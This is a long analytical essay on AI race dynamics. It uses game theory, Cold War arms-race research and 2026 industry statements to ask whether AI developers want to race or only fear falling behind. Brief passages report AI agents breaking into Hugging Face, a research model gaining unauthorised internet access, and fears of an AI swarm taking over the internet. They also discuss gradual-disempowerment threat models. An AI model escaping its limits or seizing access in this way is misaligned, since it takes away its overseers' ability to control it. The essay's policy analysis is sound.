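In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about how much authority people should give up. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view make an argument that does not involve competitors. They say that once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare it to self-driving cars, which people have good reason to use once the cars are safer than human drivers.

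Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February 2026 that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." That same month he said fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. The weapons remark gives a conditional racer's reason for handing over decisions, but the safety remark would apply even without a rival. Amodei has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

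Executives at rival companies had been defending human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

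Amodei responded on the day the Axios report appeared. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and accused Axios of blurring the difference between governing society and completing a task. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks on the topic.

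Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei considers more AI autonomy clearly desirable in many cases of driving, drug design and programming because it would save lives, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). He also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs, or to limit AI's ability to build more powerful AI on its own. He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

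Amodei's answer makes sense if b and h vary with the kind of decision. He thinks b exceeds h for many driving decisions, so he would delegate them even without competitive pressure. In government, he values self-determination above efficiency, so even a large b would not persuade him to delegate. The anonymous accounts may describe colleagues who would delegate more, but they don't show how many there are.

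People can also expect a handover without wanting one. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture, examines how people can keep control of their institutions as AI improves. Dean Ball heads strategic futures at OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people in the industry share an intuition that AI will inevitably sideline humans, not an agreement that this would be good.

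### Should AI succeed humanity?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI through rewards), thinks a handover is inevitable and that people should try to feel positive about it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-part argument:

1. Humanity has no government or shared view that could decide how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
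3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will pass to AI or to humans augmented by it. He sees this as a great transition in the history of the universe, comparable to the formation of stars and the origin of life. He said people can choose to regard such AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. He also thinks the current state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change.

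The argument for inevitability rests on the assumption that humanity cannot act together. It gives no reason to reject an agreement that would make joint action possible, so it does not amount to a Deadlock preference. Sutton's pride in the transition might amount to one. Someone who welcomes succession does not see the loss of human control as a harm, so for them h is zero or even negative, and delegation is attractive even if the AI decides no better than people.

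Patel objected that kinship is not enough. He said the Nazis were human too, and people would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. He wanted AI to have good values before it gained power. Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary. Voluntary change would give people who reject succession a say, and many would refuse if they share the views in CIP's survey.

Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, asks why the belief that AI is a worthy successor to humanity spreads, whether or not it is true. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, but they also want to think of themselves as good. The belief relieves this tension by letting them see their work as heroic, or at least unavoidable. Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest among those closest to the development of AGI. The belief draws on existing ideas, such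 as contempt for human failings, concern for the moral status of AI and the image of AIs as humanity's children. He thinks people more commonly relieve the tension by believing that it is better for "the good guys" to build AGI.

One reader of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objected that many people reach their views by reasoning, and that a similar story could explain away almost any belief, including the belief that AI is dangerous. Kulveit replied that ethics and long-range forecasting are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes. His essay contains no data on how many developers hold these beliefs, and a comforting belief could still be true.

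Kulveit's direct arguments against succession are therefore more important. Most people want their children to inherit the future, and replacing humanity could permanently destroy valuable things that nobody yet understands. He accepts that a wiser humanity might one day choose some kind of handover. That is a reason to wait, because people could still hand over power later, but if they do it now they might never get it back.

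### Many small handovers

People could lose control of their institutions without ever choosing to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state, and end in existential catastrophe, even if no AI system tried to seize power. Companies and governments have had to take some account of people because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI does more of the work, they need people's cooperation less and have less reason to serve them.

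Each handover of decisions to AI could look sensible on its own. An employer might let AI choose whom to interview, a bank might let it approve loans, and a ministry might let it assess benefit claims. Even if every system did just what its owner wanted, together these handovers would leave people with fewer decisions to influence and fewer officials to persuade.

Competition would speed this up by adding organisations whose h lies between b and b + c. But the process can happen without a race if b exceeds h for enough organisations. The insurer in the earlier example, whose h is 2, gains $2 million a year even when its rival delegates too. Suppose its customers lose the equivalent of $3 million because they can no longer ask a person to explain or reverse a decision. The total loss is then $5 million and the benefit only $4 million, but the insurer delegates anyway because it bears just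 $2 million of the loss. A thousand public agencies with the same b and h would also delegate, even with no competitors. An agreement that removed all competitive pressure would reduce c to zero but would not change their decisions.

Handing over part of a decision is also more popular than handing over all of it. In CIP's survey, 30.6% were comfortable with an AI generating their arguments on community matters and 26.6% with an AI representing those arguments, far more than the 3.7% who wanted it to decide. People could give up much of their influence this way and still formally make the final decision. They might also lose the knowledge needed to take back control. Castro reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science.

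This outcome is far from certain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. People who noticed the loss could interrupt that progress, for example by voting for laws that require human decisions, and the Swiss surveys found growing support for human control. But people can organise resistance more easily against one large handover than against thousands of small ones, each of which takes very little power from any one person.

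## How can a wish to race be told apart from a fear of falling behind?

A company that develops AI at full speed may want a general race, or it may only fear losing one. Statisticians call this an identification problem: both motives produce the same conduct, so observing more of that conduct does not show which one is behind it.

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be a conditional or an unconditional racer. Both kinds would race, so counting rapid releases should not change those odds. The odds should change only with evidence that one kind would produce more often than the other.

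### Why the actors' own statements may mislead

Asking a company whether it wants to race may not settle the question, because both kinds of racer have reasons to misstate their preferences. A conditional racer may pretend to be happy with a race, because a party that seems ready to walk away from a negotiation tends to get better terms. An unconditional racer may pretend that it would stop if its rivals did. This claim carries little risk as long as the rivals are unlikely to agree, and it lets the company blame them for the race.

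*Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) lists this kind of strategic misrepresentation among the sources of uncertainty that complicate arms races. It also lists imperfect intelligence about what a rival is building, problems of interpretation (a state can see a rival's weapons but not their purpose) and problems of control (part of a government acts against its leaders' wishes). A new AI data centre raises the problem of interpretation, because a company could use it to train a more capable model or to serve existing customers.

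Downs and colleagues classify arms races by the preferences behind them. They rank each state's outcomes separately, so "prisoner's dilemma" can describe one state's ranking as well as a whole game, and an analyst can pair any two rankings, even different ones. They leave out the game of chicken because they consider it too unstable to explain a race in which both sides keep arming. But they note that some of the games they exclude can still lead to an arms race when the players lack perfect information.

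This approach requires an observer to establish each competitor's preferences separately. Four kinds of evidence can help: how the actor itself ranks the outcomes, how it reacts when a rival accepts its terms, how it responds when a rival speeds up or slows down, and how it answers a proposed agreement that binds nobody unless everyone signs.

### Asking politicians to rank the outcomes

The psychologist Scott Plous tried the direct approach during the Cold War. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1985) used survey data from the United States Senate and from people standing in for the Soviet political elite, along with political declarations from both countries. Researchers had usually modelled the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both superpowers face the same matrix of payoffs and know it. Plous concluded that the two sides saw different matrices, and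 that neither was correct.

He called this situation a perceptual dilemma. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, defines it by three conditions:

- Both sides like mutual arms reductions best.
- Both regard disarming while the other side arms as the worst outcome.
- Both believe that the other side would most like to arm alone.

Each side's own ranking therefore has R at the top and S at the bottom, as in a stag hunt. But each side attributes to the other a ranking with T at the top. If A attributes the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma to B, A sees this game:

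| The game as A sees it | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A thinks racing is B's dominant strategy, so it expects B to race and races too, because that gives it 2 rather than 1. B reasons the same way about A. Both end up with 2, although mutual restraint would give each 4.

The 1993 evidence includes a survey in which members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset estimated the preferences of Soviet and American leaders. Plous accepted that those preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, but argued that a perceptual dilemma had since become the more accurate model.

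Some of the samples support this conclusion better than others. Senators could report American preferences firsthand, although a politician who prefers an arms race has good reason not to tell a researcher. The stand-ins for Soviet leaders and the legislators in Australia and Israel could only guess at Soviet preferences, so their answers are better evidence of how the race looked to informed outsiders than of what Soviet leaders wanted.

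A government may believe that its rival would most like to arm alone and still not know whether the rival is a conditional or an unconditional racer. If it mistakes a conditional racer for an unconditional one, it may never offer a treaty that the rival would have accepted.

A survey of AI developers would therefore need to ask about R and P directly, for example by asking whether they would prefer a halt certain to bind every competitor or a world where everyone continued. The question would have to specify what the halt covered and how long it lasted. Anonymous responses would reduce developers' temptation to bargain or blame others. The survey could also ask developers how they expect their rivals to answer. If most preferred the halt but expected their rivals to refuse it, they would be in something like a perceptual dilemma, and publishing the results might change their behaviour.

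### When the rival accepts: the disarmament talks of 1955

An actor that promises to stop if its rival does faces a harder test once the rival agrees. If it was racing only because it feared falling behind, it now has what it asked for, but if it wants to race regardless, it needs a new objection.

On 10 May 1955, during disarmament talks with the United States in a United Nations subcommittee, the Soviet Union proposed a plan to reduce armaments and prohibit atomic weapons. By that month the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty, according to *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista, 1990), but the talks failed.

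Evangelista classified this failure as a case of Deadlock because declassified American documents suggested that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time. A similar failure could have come from a prisoner's dilemma, in which both governments wanted a treaty but neither trusted the other to keep it. The documents include records of National Security Council meetings on 19 May and 30 June, and June memoranda from the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Officials produced them in the weeks after the Soviet proposal, when they had to decide how to respond.

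His evidence for Deadlock concerns American preferences. Under Oye's definition, one unwilling side is enough for Deadlock, so the label does not depend on what the Soviet Union wanted. If Soviet leaders sincerely wanted the treaty, the two countries were in the mixed game, where only one side prefers the race. But an unconditional racer can propose a treaty it expects the other side to reject. The Soviet Union announced a second series of reductions in May 1956, which is some evidence of sincerity, although governments also cut their forces to save money.

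This case makes political declarations, which Plous used alongside his surveys, look like weak evidence. On Evangelista's reading, the American government did not want a disarmament deal even while its diplomats were negotiating one. Plous and Evangelista may both be right about the superpowers' preferences, since a country can move from Deadlock to a prisoner's dilemma over time.

Internal records are more reliable than public statements, but they can take decades to emerge. In 1982, officials refused to declassify much of the Secretary of Defense's memorandum, including passages that Evangelista later quoted. He obtained the full text in July 1989, 34 years after it was written. Outsiders who want to know what an AI company's leaders say to one another may have to rely on leaks and court cases.

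Evangelista also objects to treating a state as a single player. The theory of Tit-for-Tat, a strategy of cooperating first, then copying the other side's last move, rests on that assumption and so leaves out domestic pressure to arm. He is equally doubtful about GRIT, a strategy of small, announced concessions that invite a response. Its supporters blame failed cooperation on individual leaders' misperceptions, but reassuring a leader achieves little if a powerful coalition at home wants the weapons.

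An AI company can be similarly divided. Its safety researchers might welcome a general pause that its investors would oppose. If the company then withdrew from talks, the withdrawal would show which group had prevailed, and a change of leadership could reverse the decision.

A conditional racer may also withdraw because it doubts that the other side would comply, so withdrawal does not always indicate Deadlock. On 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would inspect each other from the air. A demand for more inspection can come from a genuine fear of cheating, or it can be a polite way to avoid agreeing. One way to find out is to accept the demand and see whether another follows.

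### Opening with a concession

A government can also test its rival by restraining itself first. An experiment in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987) compared a strategy that matched the other player's moves from the start with one that cooperated unconditionally before it began matching. The cooperative opening drew more cooperation in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma.

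The payoffs explain the difference. Players in a perceptual dilemma prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, so they need only enough reassurance to risk it. Players in a prisoner's dilemma or in Deadlock would rather take advantage of a rival that holds back, at least if they expect no retaliation. A friendly response to a concession is therefore good evidence against Deadlock, but an exploitative one fits both Deadlock and a prisoner's dilemma.

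A concession can harm the side that makes it if the rival exploits it. Plous recommended a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives, which would limit the harm. An AI laboratory could similarly announce that it would delay one training run by a month and extend the delay only if its competitors did something comparable.

### Watching how people respond to a rival

An observer can also watch how an actor responds when its rival slows down. An actor that slows down whenever its rival does is probably not in Deadlock, because a Deadlock player would do better to keep going. But continuing at full speed doesn't show that an actor is in Deadlock, since it may instead be exploiting its rival in a prisoner's dilemma.

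Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied such responses in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, using a game whose payoffs within each round form a Deadlock. They recruited people online, paired them as competing companies and analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, the two players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward by one step and unsafe development by 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

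The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from each round. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. Domingos and Han set the maximum at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups.

Consider players who make the same choice in every round. Two safe players each expect half the prize plus nine rounds at 1 unit, or 59. Two unsafe players each expect (1 − risk) × (50 + 9 × 2), or 68 × (1 − risk). Mutual safety therefore pays more once the maximum risk exceeds 1 − 59/68, which is the threshold of about 13.2%. The same method gives the payoffs when one player is safe and the other unsafe:

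| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |

The game would have been a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk had been between 13.2% and 51.5%, and no group faced a risk in that range. The experiment therefore compares a Deadlock with two stag hunts, at least for players who never vary their choices. A player who does vary them can choose unsafe development once, then copy a safe opponent, and will win by half a step at almost no risk.

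The three groups differed much less in their behaviour than in their incentives. Players chose safe development more than a third of the time in the Deadlock, and unsafe development more than half the time in the stag hunts. An observer who knew only how often a pair raced could not have confidently identified which game it was playing.

Even the gap of eight percentage points is uncertain. Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing their first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once they accounted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

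### The opponent's last move and the taste for risk

Domingos and Han registered in advance their main predictions that players would act more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that attitudes to risk would predict unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. They measured attitudes to risk by asking each player to choose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70.

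The opponent's previous move was a better predictor of unsafe choices. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one, which would raise a 45% chance to about 66%. Players who chose unsafe development in the first round also tended to choose it later.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one further ahead was less likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses.

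These findings are exploratory, because Domingos and Han looked for them after their registered predictions had failed. Domingos and Han also warn against reading the findings as causal, since each choice depends on the whole history of the race. When a further analysis allowed some pairs to be more inclined to unsafe play than others, the effect of the opponent's last move narrowly missed statistical significance for players who had just played safe themselves.

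Still, the results fit a fear of falling behind better than a love of danger. They do not rule out a wish to race, because an actor who would race regardless of what others do might not enjoy risk. It may believe that the risk is small or that faster AI will save lives, and a choice between gambles does not measure either belief.

Real companies' responses to rivals are harder to measure. Two laboratories may speed up together because both can get better chips, or one may release a model soon after its rival because it learned from the rival's work. The clearest evidence would come from how a competitor reacted when a laboratory had to stop for reasons of its own, such as an accident or a court order. If the competitor slowed down too, it would be passing up a chance to get ahead, which an unconditional racer has no reason to do.

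### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Domingos and Han, repeated the two-player race with large language models as the players. They compared seven models using the human data from the original experiment.

Over the first five rounds, humans chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%, but two groups can race about equally often while following different rules. The opponent's previous move was the best predictor of a human's next choice, whereas no single factor predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well.

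Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model could follow the game. They ran their main audit on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly in 97.4% of its answers but worked out the current state of the race in only 37.0% and the next state in 22.2%. The audit shows that a model can recite the rules and make valid moves without keeping track of the race, though it does not show how well the seven followed the game.

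The wording of the task also affected choices. A card that spelled out the immediate consequences of each move raised unsafe play from 52.0% to 60.8%, although the margins of error overlapped. In another check, Pham and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the same game through different stories. The story changed the moves only when P, rather than Q, stood for safe development.

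An actor with a settled ranking of the outcomes would ignore labels like these. Instructions about character also had a large effect in races with three to five players. When GPT-5-nano was in the lead, it chose unsafe development 19.7% of the time with no assigned character and 63.2% with a strongly risk-seeking one. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a language model prefers to race, and even weaker evidence about the people who run AI companies.

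### An agreement that binds only if everyone signs

Conditional and unconditional racers differ in how they rank R and P, so the most informative test would offer a choice between just those two outcomes. An agreement comes close to this if it has reliable verification and takes effect only when every competitor has signed. With two competitors, A's payoffs are:

| | B signs | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
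| **A signs** | R | P |
| **A refuses** | P | P |

S and T are no longer possible, because nobody can end up restraining alone and A cannot hold B to an agreement that A has refused. A's signature makes a difference only if B also signs, in which case it replaces mutual racing with mutual restraint. A conditional racer should sign, since it prefers mutual restraint and loses nothing if B refuses. An unconditional racer should refuse, because it would rather both sides race.

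A signature can still be insincere if others are likely to refuse. Suppose mutual restraint would leave an unconditional racer 10 points worse off than mutual racing, and signing would improve its reputation by 2 points. If it sees only a 10% chance that all its competitors will sign, it should sign, because the expected loss of 1 point is smaller than the gain in reputation. If every competitor has already signed, it would lose the full 10 points by signing and should refuse. The last signature is therefore the strongest evidence that a signer is willing to accept restraint.

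The rule that everyone must sign also has to be believable. If A expects its competitors to go ahead with a smaller agreement without it, A might get T by refusing, and T is the outcome that even a conditional racer likes best.

### What a refusal proves

Refusing an ideal agreement would show that an actor prefers mutual racing to that form of restraint. Real agreements have flaws, and a conditional racer may refuse because of them. Changing the offer can help to distinguish the reasons:

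| Reason for refusing | Change that should win a signature |
|---|---|
| Rivals might cheat | Stronger verification, or a short trial |
| Enforcement is too intrusive | Lighter inspections, or an inspector the actor trusts |
| The halt is too long or too broad | A fixed end date or a narrower limit |
| The actor is holding out for better terms | A credible final offer |
| The actor prefers the race | None |

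A refusal is stronger evidence of a wish to race when the offer was better. Suppose an unconditional racer would refuse an offer 90% of the time, and a conditional racer would refuse it 30% of the time because of the offer's flaws. For the observer who began with even odds, a refusal should raise the estimate that the actor is an unconditional racer from 50% to 75%. If better terms reduced the conditional racer's refusals to 10%, a refusal would raise the estimate to 90%.

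An actor that turned down every reasonable version of the agreement would almost certainly be in Deadlock. It might not stay there, because new evidence of a higher risk could give it reason to sign.

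## What share of the actors who matter in AI would rather race?

Nobody has measured what share of the actors who matter in AI would rather race, and any estimate depends on what one counts. Suppose five companies lead the field, and only one, which owns 40% of the computing power, would rather race than see everyone restrained. The share would be 20% if one counts companies and 40% if one counts computing power. Among the people who work on AI, it could be much higher or lower, because employees often disagree with their chief executives. Counting governments would change the answer again.

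No company or government has yet had to decide whether to sign a verifiable agreement that takes effect only if everyone signs, which would be the most direct test. The next best evidence is a stated objection to slowing down that would still apply if every rival stopped. In the estimates below, an actor is a confirmed unconditional racer if it has made such an objection, and a possible one if its statements fit an unconditional preference for racing but could also be explained another way.

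### The employees who asked for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace such development.

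More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios reported that OpenAI also helped shape the wording.

The signatories describe themselves as racing only because others do. They say each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. That would be useful if many developers want restraint but wrongly believe their rivals don't.

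The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the many signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down later.

Someone who would refuse a halt today could still want that option. In the earlier example, winning is worth 10, losing −4 and catastrophe −90, so mutual racing beats mutual restraint below a risk of 3.2%. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk will prove to be 1% and a 10% chance that it will prove to be 15%. The average is 2.4%, which makes an open race worth 0.77 to the employee. The employee prefers that to a permanent halt, and so is in Deadlock today, but should still sign, because the prospect would be worth 1.86 if everyone could wait for the evidence and halt only if the risk proved to be 15%.

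A signature is therefore weak evidence of what the signer would choose now. It is stronger evidence that the signer is not an accelerationist, because someone who thought every slowdown harmful would not want governments to build the tools for one.

The number of signatures cannot be turned into a percentage either, because the signatories volunteered and nobody knows how many of their colleagues read the statement and declined. Some may have declined because they want to race, and others because they wanted a stronger statement or did not trust the American government.

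### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the July statement and called for a slowdown to begin. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet.

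He proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
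3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now sees more value in a pause and expects that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely.

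If a halt bound everyone, the argument about authoritarian states would no longer apply, but the other two would. Amodei therefore appears to be an unconditional racer when the alternative is an indefinite halt, although he leads the campaign for a slower pace. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible, so his preference depends on his estimate of the risk, as it does in the models.

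Amodei wants to keep American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic maintains that democracies must lead in AI. These positions don't show whether either would rather race than see everyone restrained, because an actor who would prefer restraint for everyone could also want to hold a rival back.

### How other company heads replied

The proposal divided the industry within days. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, collected the main reactions for the Associated Press:

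| Company head | Reply | Coordinated slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" | For |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "The direction is correct", though the details need work | For |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | For |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomes "deliberate pacing", but not under the control of "a handful of entities" | Unclear |
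| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each company should set its own safe pace | Against |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Market forces are enough, and no new laws are necessary | Against |

Nadella may favour coordination if it includes more countries, companies and academics. He objects to a few laboratories running it, but it is unclear whether he would accept the slowdown they propose. Among American developers whose heads took a clear position, four support coordinated slowing (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) and Meta opposes it. This count does not include the Chinese laboratories.

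Actors risk little by endorsing a slowdown while nobody can impose one. President Trump played down the idea the day after Amodei published it, which made it even less likely that anyone who endorsed it would have to slow down. An endorsement can also be a poor guide to conduct. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and launched xAI a few months later. A conditional racer might do both, but so might someone who hoped to slow his rivals.

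Suppose that 80% of conditional racers would publicly endorse coordinated slowing, and that 40% of unconditional racers would do so to protect their reputations. An observer who starts with even odds should then put the chance that a supporter is an unconditional racer at 33%, and the chance that an opponent is one at 75%. These percentages are invented, but public answers should shift an observer's estimate by roughly this much, which is well short of settling whether an actor is an unconditional racer.

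### Are Zuckerberg and Huang in Deadlock?

An actor can oppose coordination without preferring a race. Zuckerberg told NBC News that he saw no need for "some kind of industrywide coordination" (Reuters, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026), but he thinks each laboratory should take whatever time it needs when it finds a problem. His main argument is commercial, that people will not want to use agents that don't do what they ask (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026).

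Someone who believes this expects companies to slow down on their own whenever they should. Coordination would then add nothing, and someone who also thought it harmless would be close to indifferent between R and P. To be in Deadlock, Zuckerberg would have to think a shared slowdown made things worse. He has said he expects AI to bring "a very positive future for everyone", which suggests he would regret a long delay. But he has not said he would refuse a limit that was certain to bind all his competitors.

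But Zuckerberg also wrote, in a post described in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), that one of the best ways to develop AI safely is to devote most computing power to serving people "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is the process that Amodei wants to limit. A common limit on it might suit Meta if the company plans to use most of its computing power to serve people instead.

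Meta's own record clearly weakens the commercial argument for leaving companies alone. Reuters notes that in August the company agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims that it had misled consumers about harm to children on its platforms. But Zuckerberg could sincerely believe the argument even if it is a bad one, and he could do so without wanting a race.

Meta is also divided. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July statement, as did Summer Yue, its director of alignment and risk, and Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research. Zhao said AI was progressing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for". Meta's answer to a binding offer could depend on which side prevails inside the company.

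Huang comes closer to stating a Deadlock preference. He said at a conference in September that a company should pause and fix a product it finds unsafe, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". He called having to choose between speed and safety "a false choice". If speed doesn't reduce safety, a general slowdown would delay products for no benefit.

Huang also has a different stake in the outcome from the developers. Nvidia sells chips to many of the competitors, so it can sell more when more of them race, and a general slowdown would hurt its business even if every customer welcomed it. His statements therefore match his commercial interests. Still, he accepts that an unsafe product is a reason to stop, and he has not said what he would do if the danger came from the whole industry's pace.

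### What the companies have done since

Four days after Amodei's essay appeared, Eric Hal Schwartz pointed out in a TechRadar opinion piece, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, that none of the companies calling for restraint had said which of its forthcoming models it would delay. The complaint is fair, but a company willing to slow down only if everyone did would also keep going until then.

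OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company had also stopped some training after the Hugging Face break-in, which Altman called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios.

These pauses show, as Altman's words could not, that OpenAI will give up some speed even when its rivals have not agreed to do the same. But the company was repairing a specific failure, which is what Zuckerberg and Huang recommend. Meta says it delayed its Muse agent by several months for similar reasons. A firm that wanted everyone to race would also stop to fix a system that had escaped its control, since another escape could set it back by far more than eleven days.

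OpenAI's eleven-day pause was too short to tell us much about whether competitors would slow down too. Companies plan training runs over months, so a rival could easily have gone through those eleven days without changing anything that outsiders would notice.

Anthropic has done the most to act on its proposal. In his November essay, Amodei says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has committed to admitting them too. Inviting evaluators in helps a company prepare if it expects to sign an agreement. It would also suit a company that only wanted to look responsible, though it would risk the evaluators finding problems.

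### The American government

Trump has rejected a slowdown more plainly than any of the company heads, and he gives China as the reason. Asked on 13 September whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he said the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he was open to some "guardrails" but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

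Fear of losing to China is a conditional racer's reason, but Trump also believes that his side is winning and that the risk is small, and those beliefs fit the front-runner's Deadlock described earlier. A president with those beliefs could refuse a permanent halt even if it fully bound China, though he might accept a slower pace that preserved the American lead.

Vice President JD Vance has said less about what he wants. His remark in September that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" is about the companies and doesn't reveal his own ranking. In a May 2025 interview, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. That is the answer of a conditional racer, or at least of someone who had not yet considered a joint halt.

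Other American politicians disagree with the president or with one another. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but feared losing the country's edge over China. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called for decisive action to slow development. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged significant legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident.

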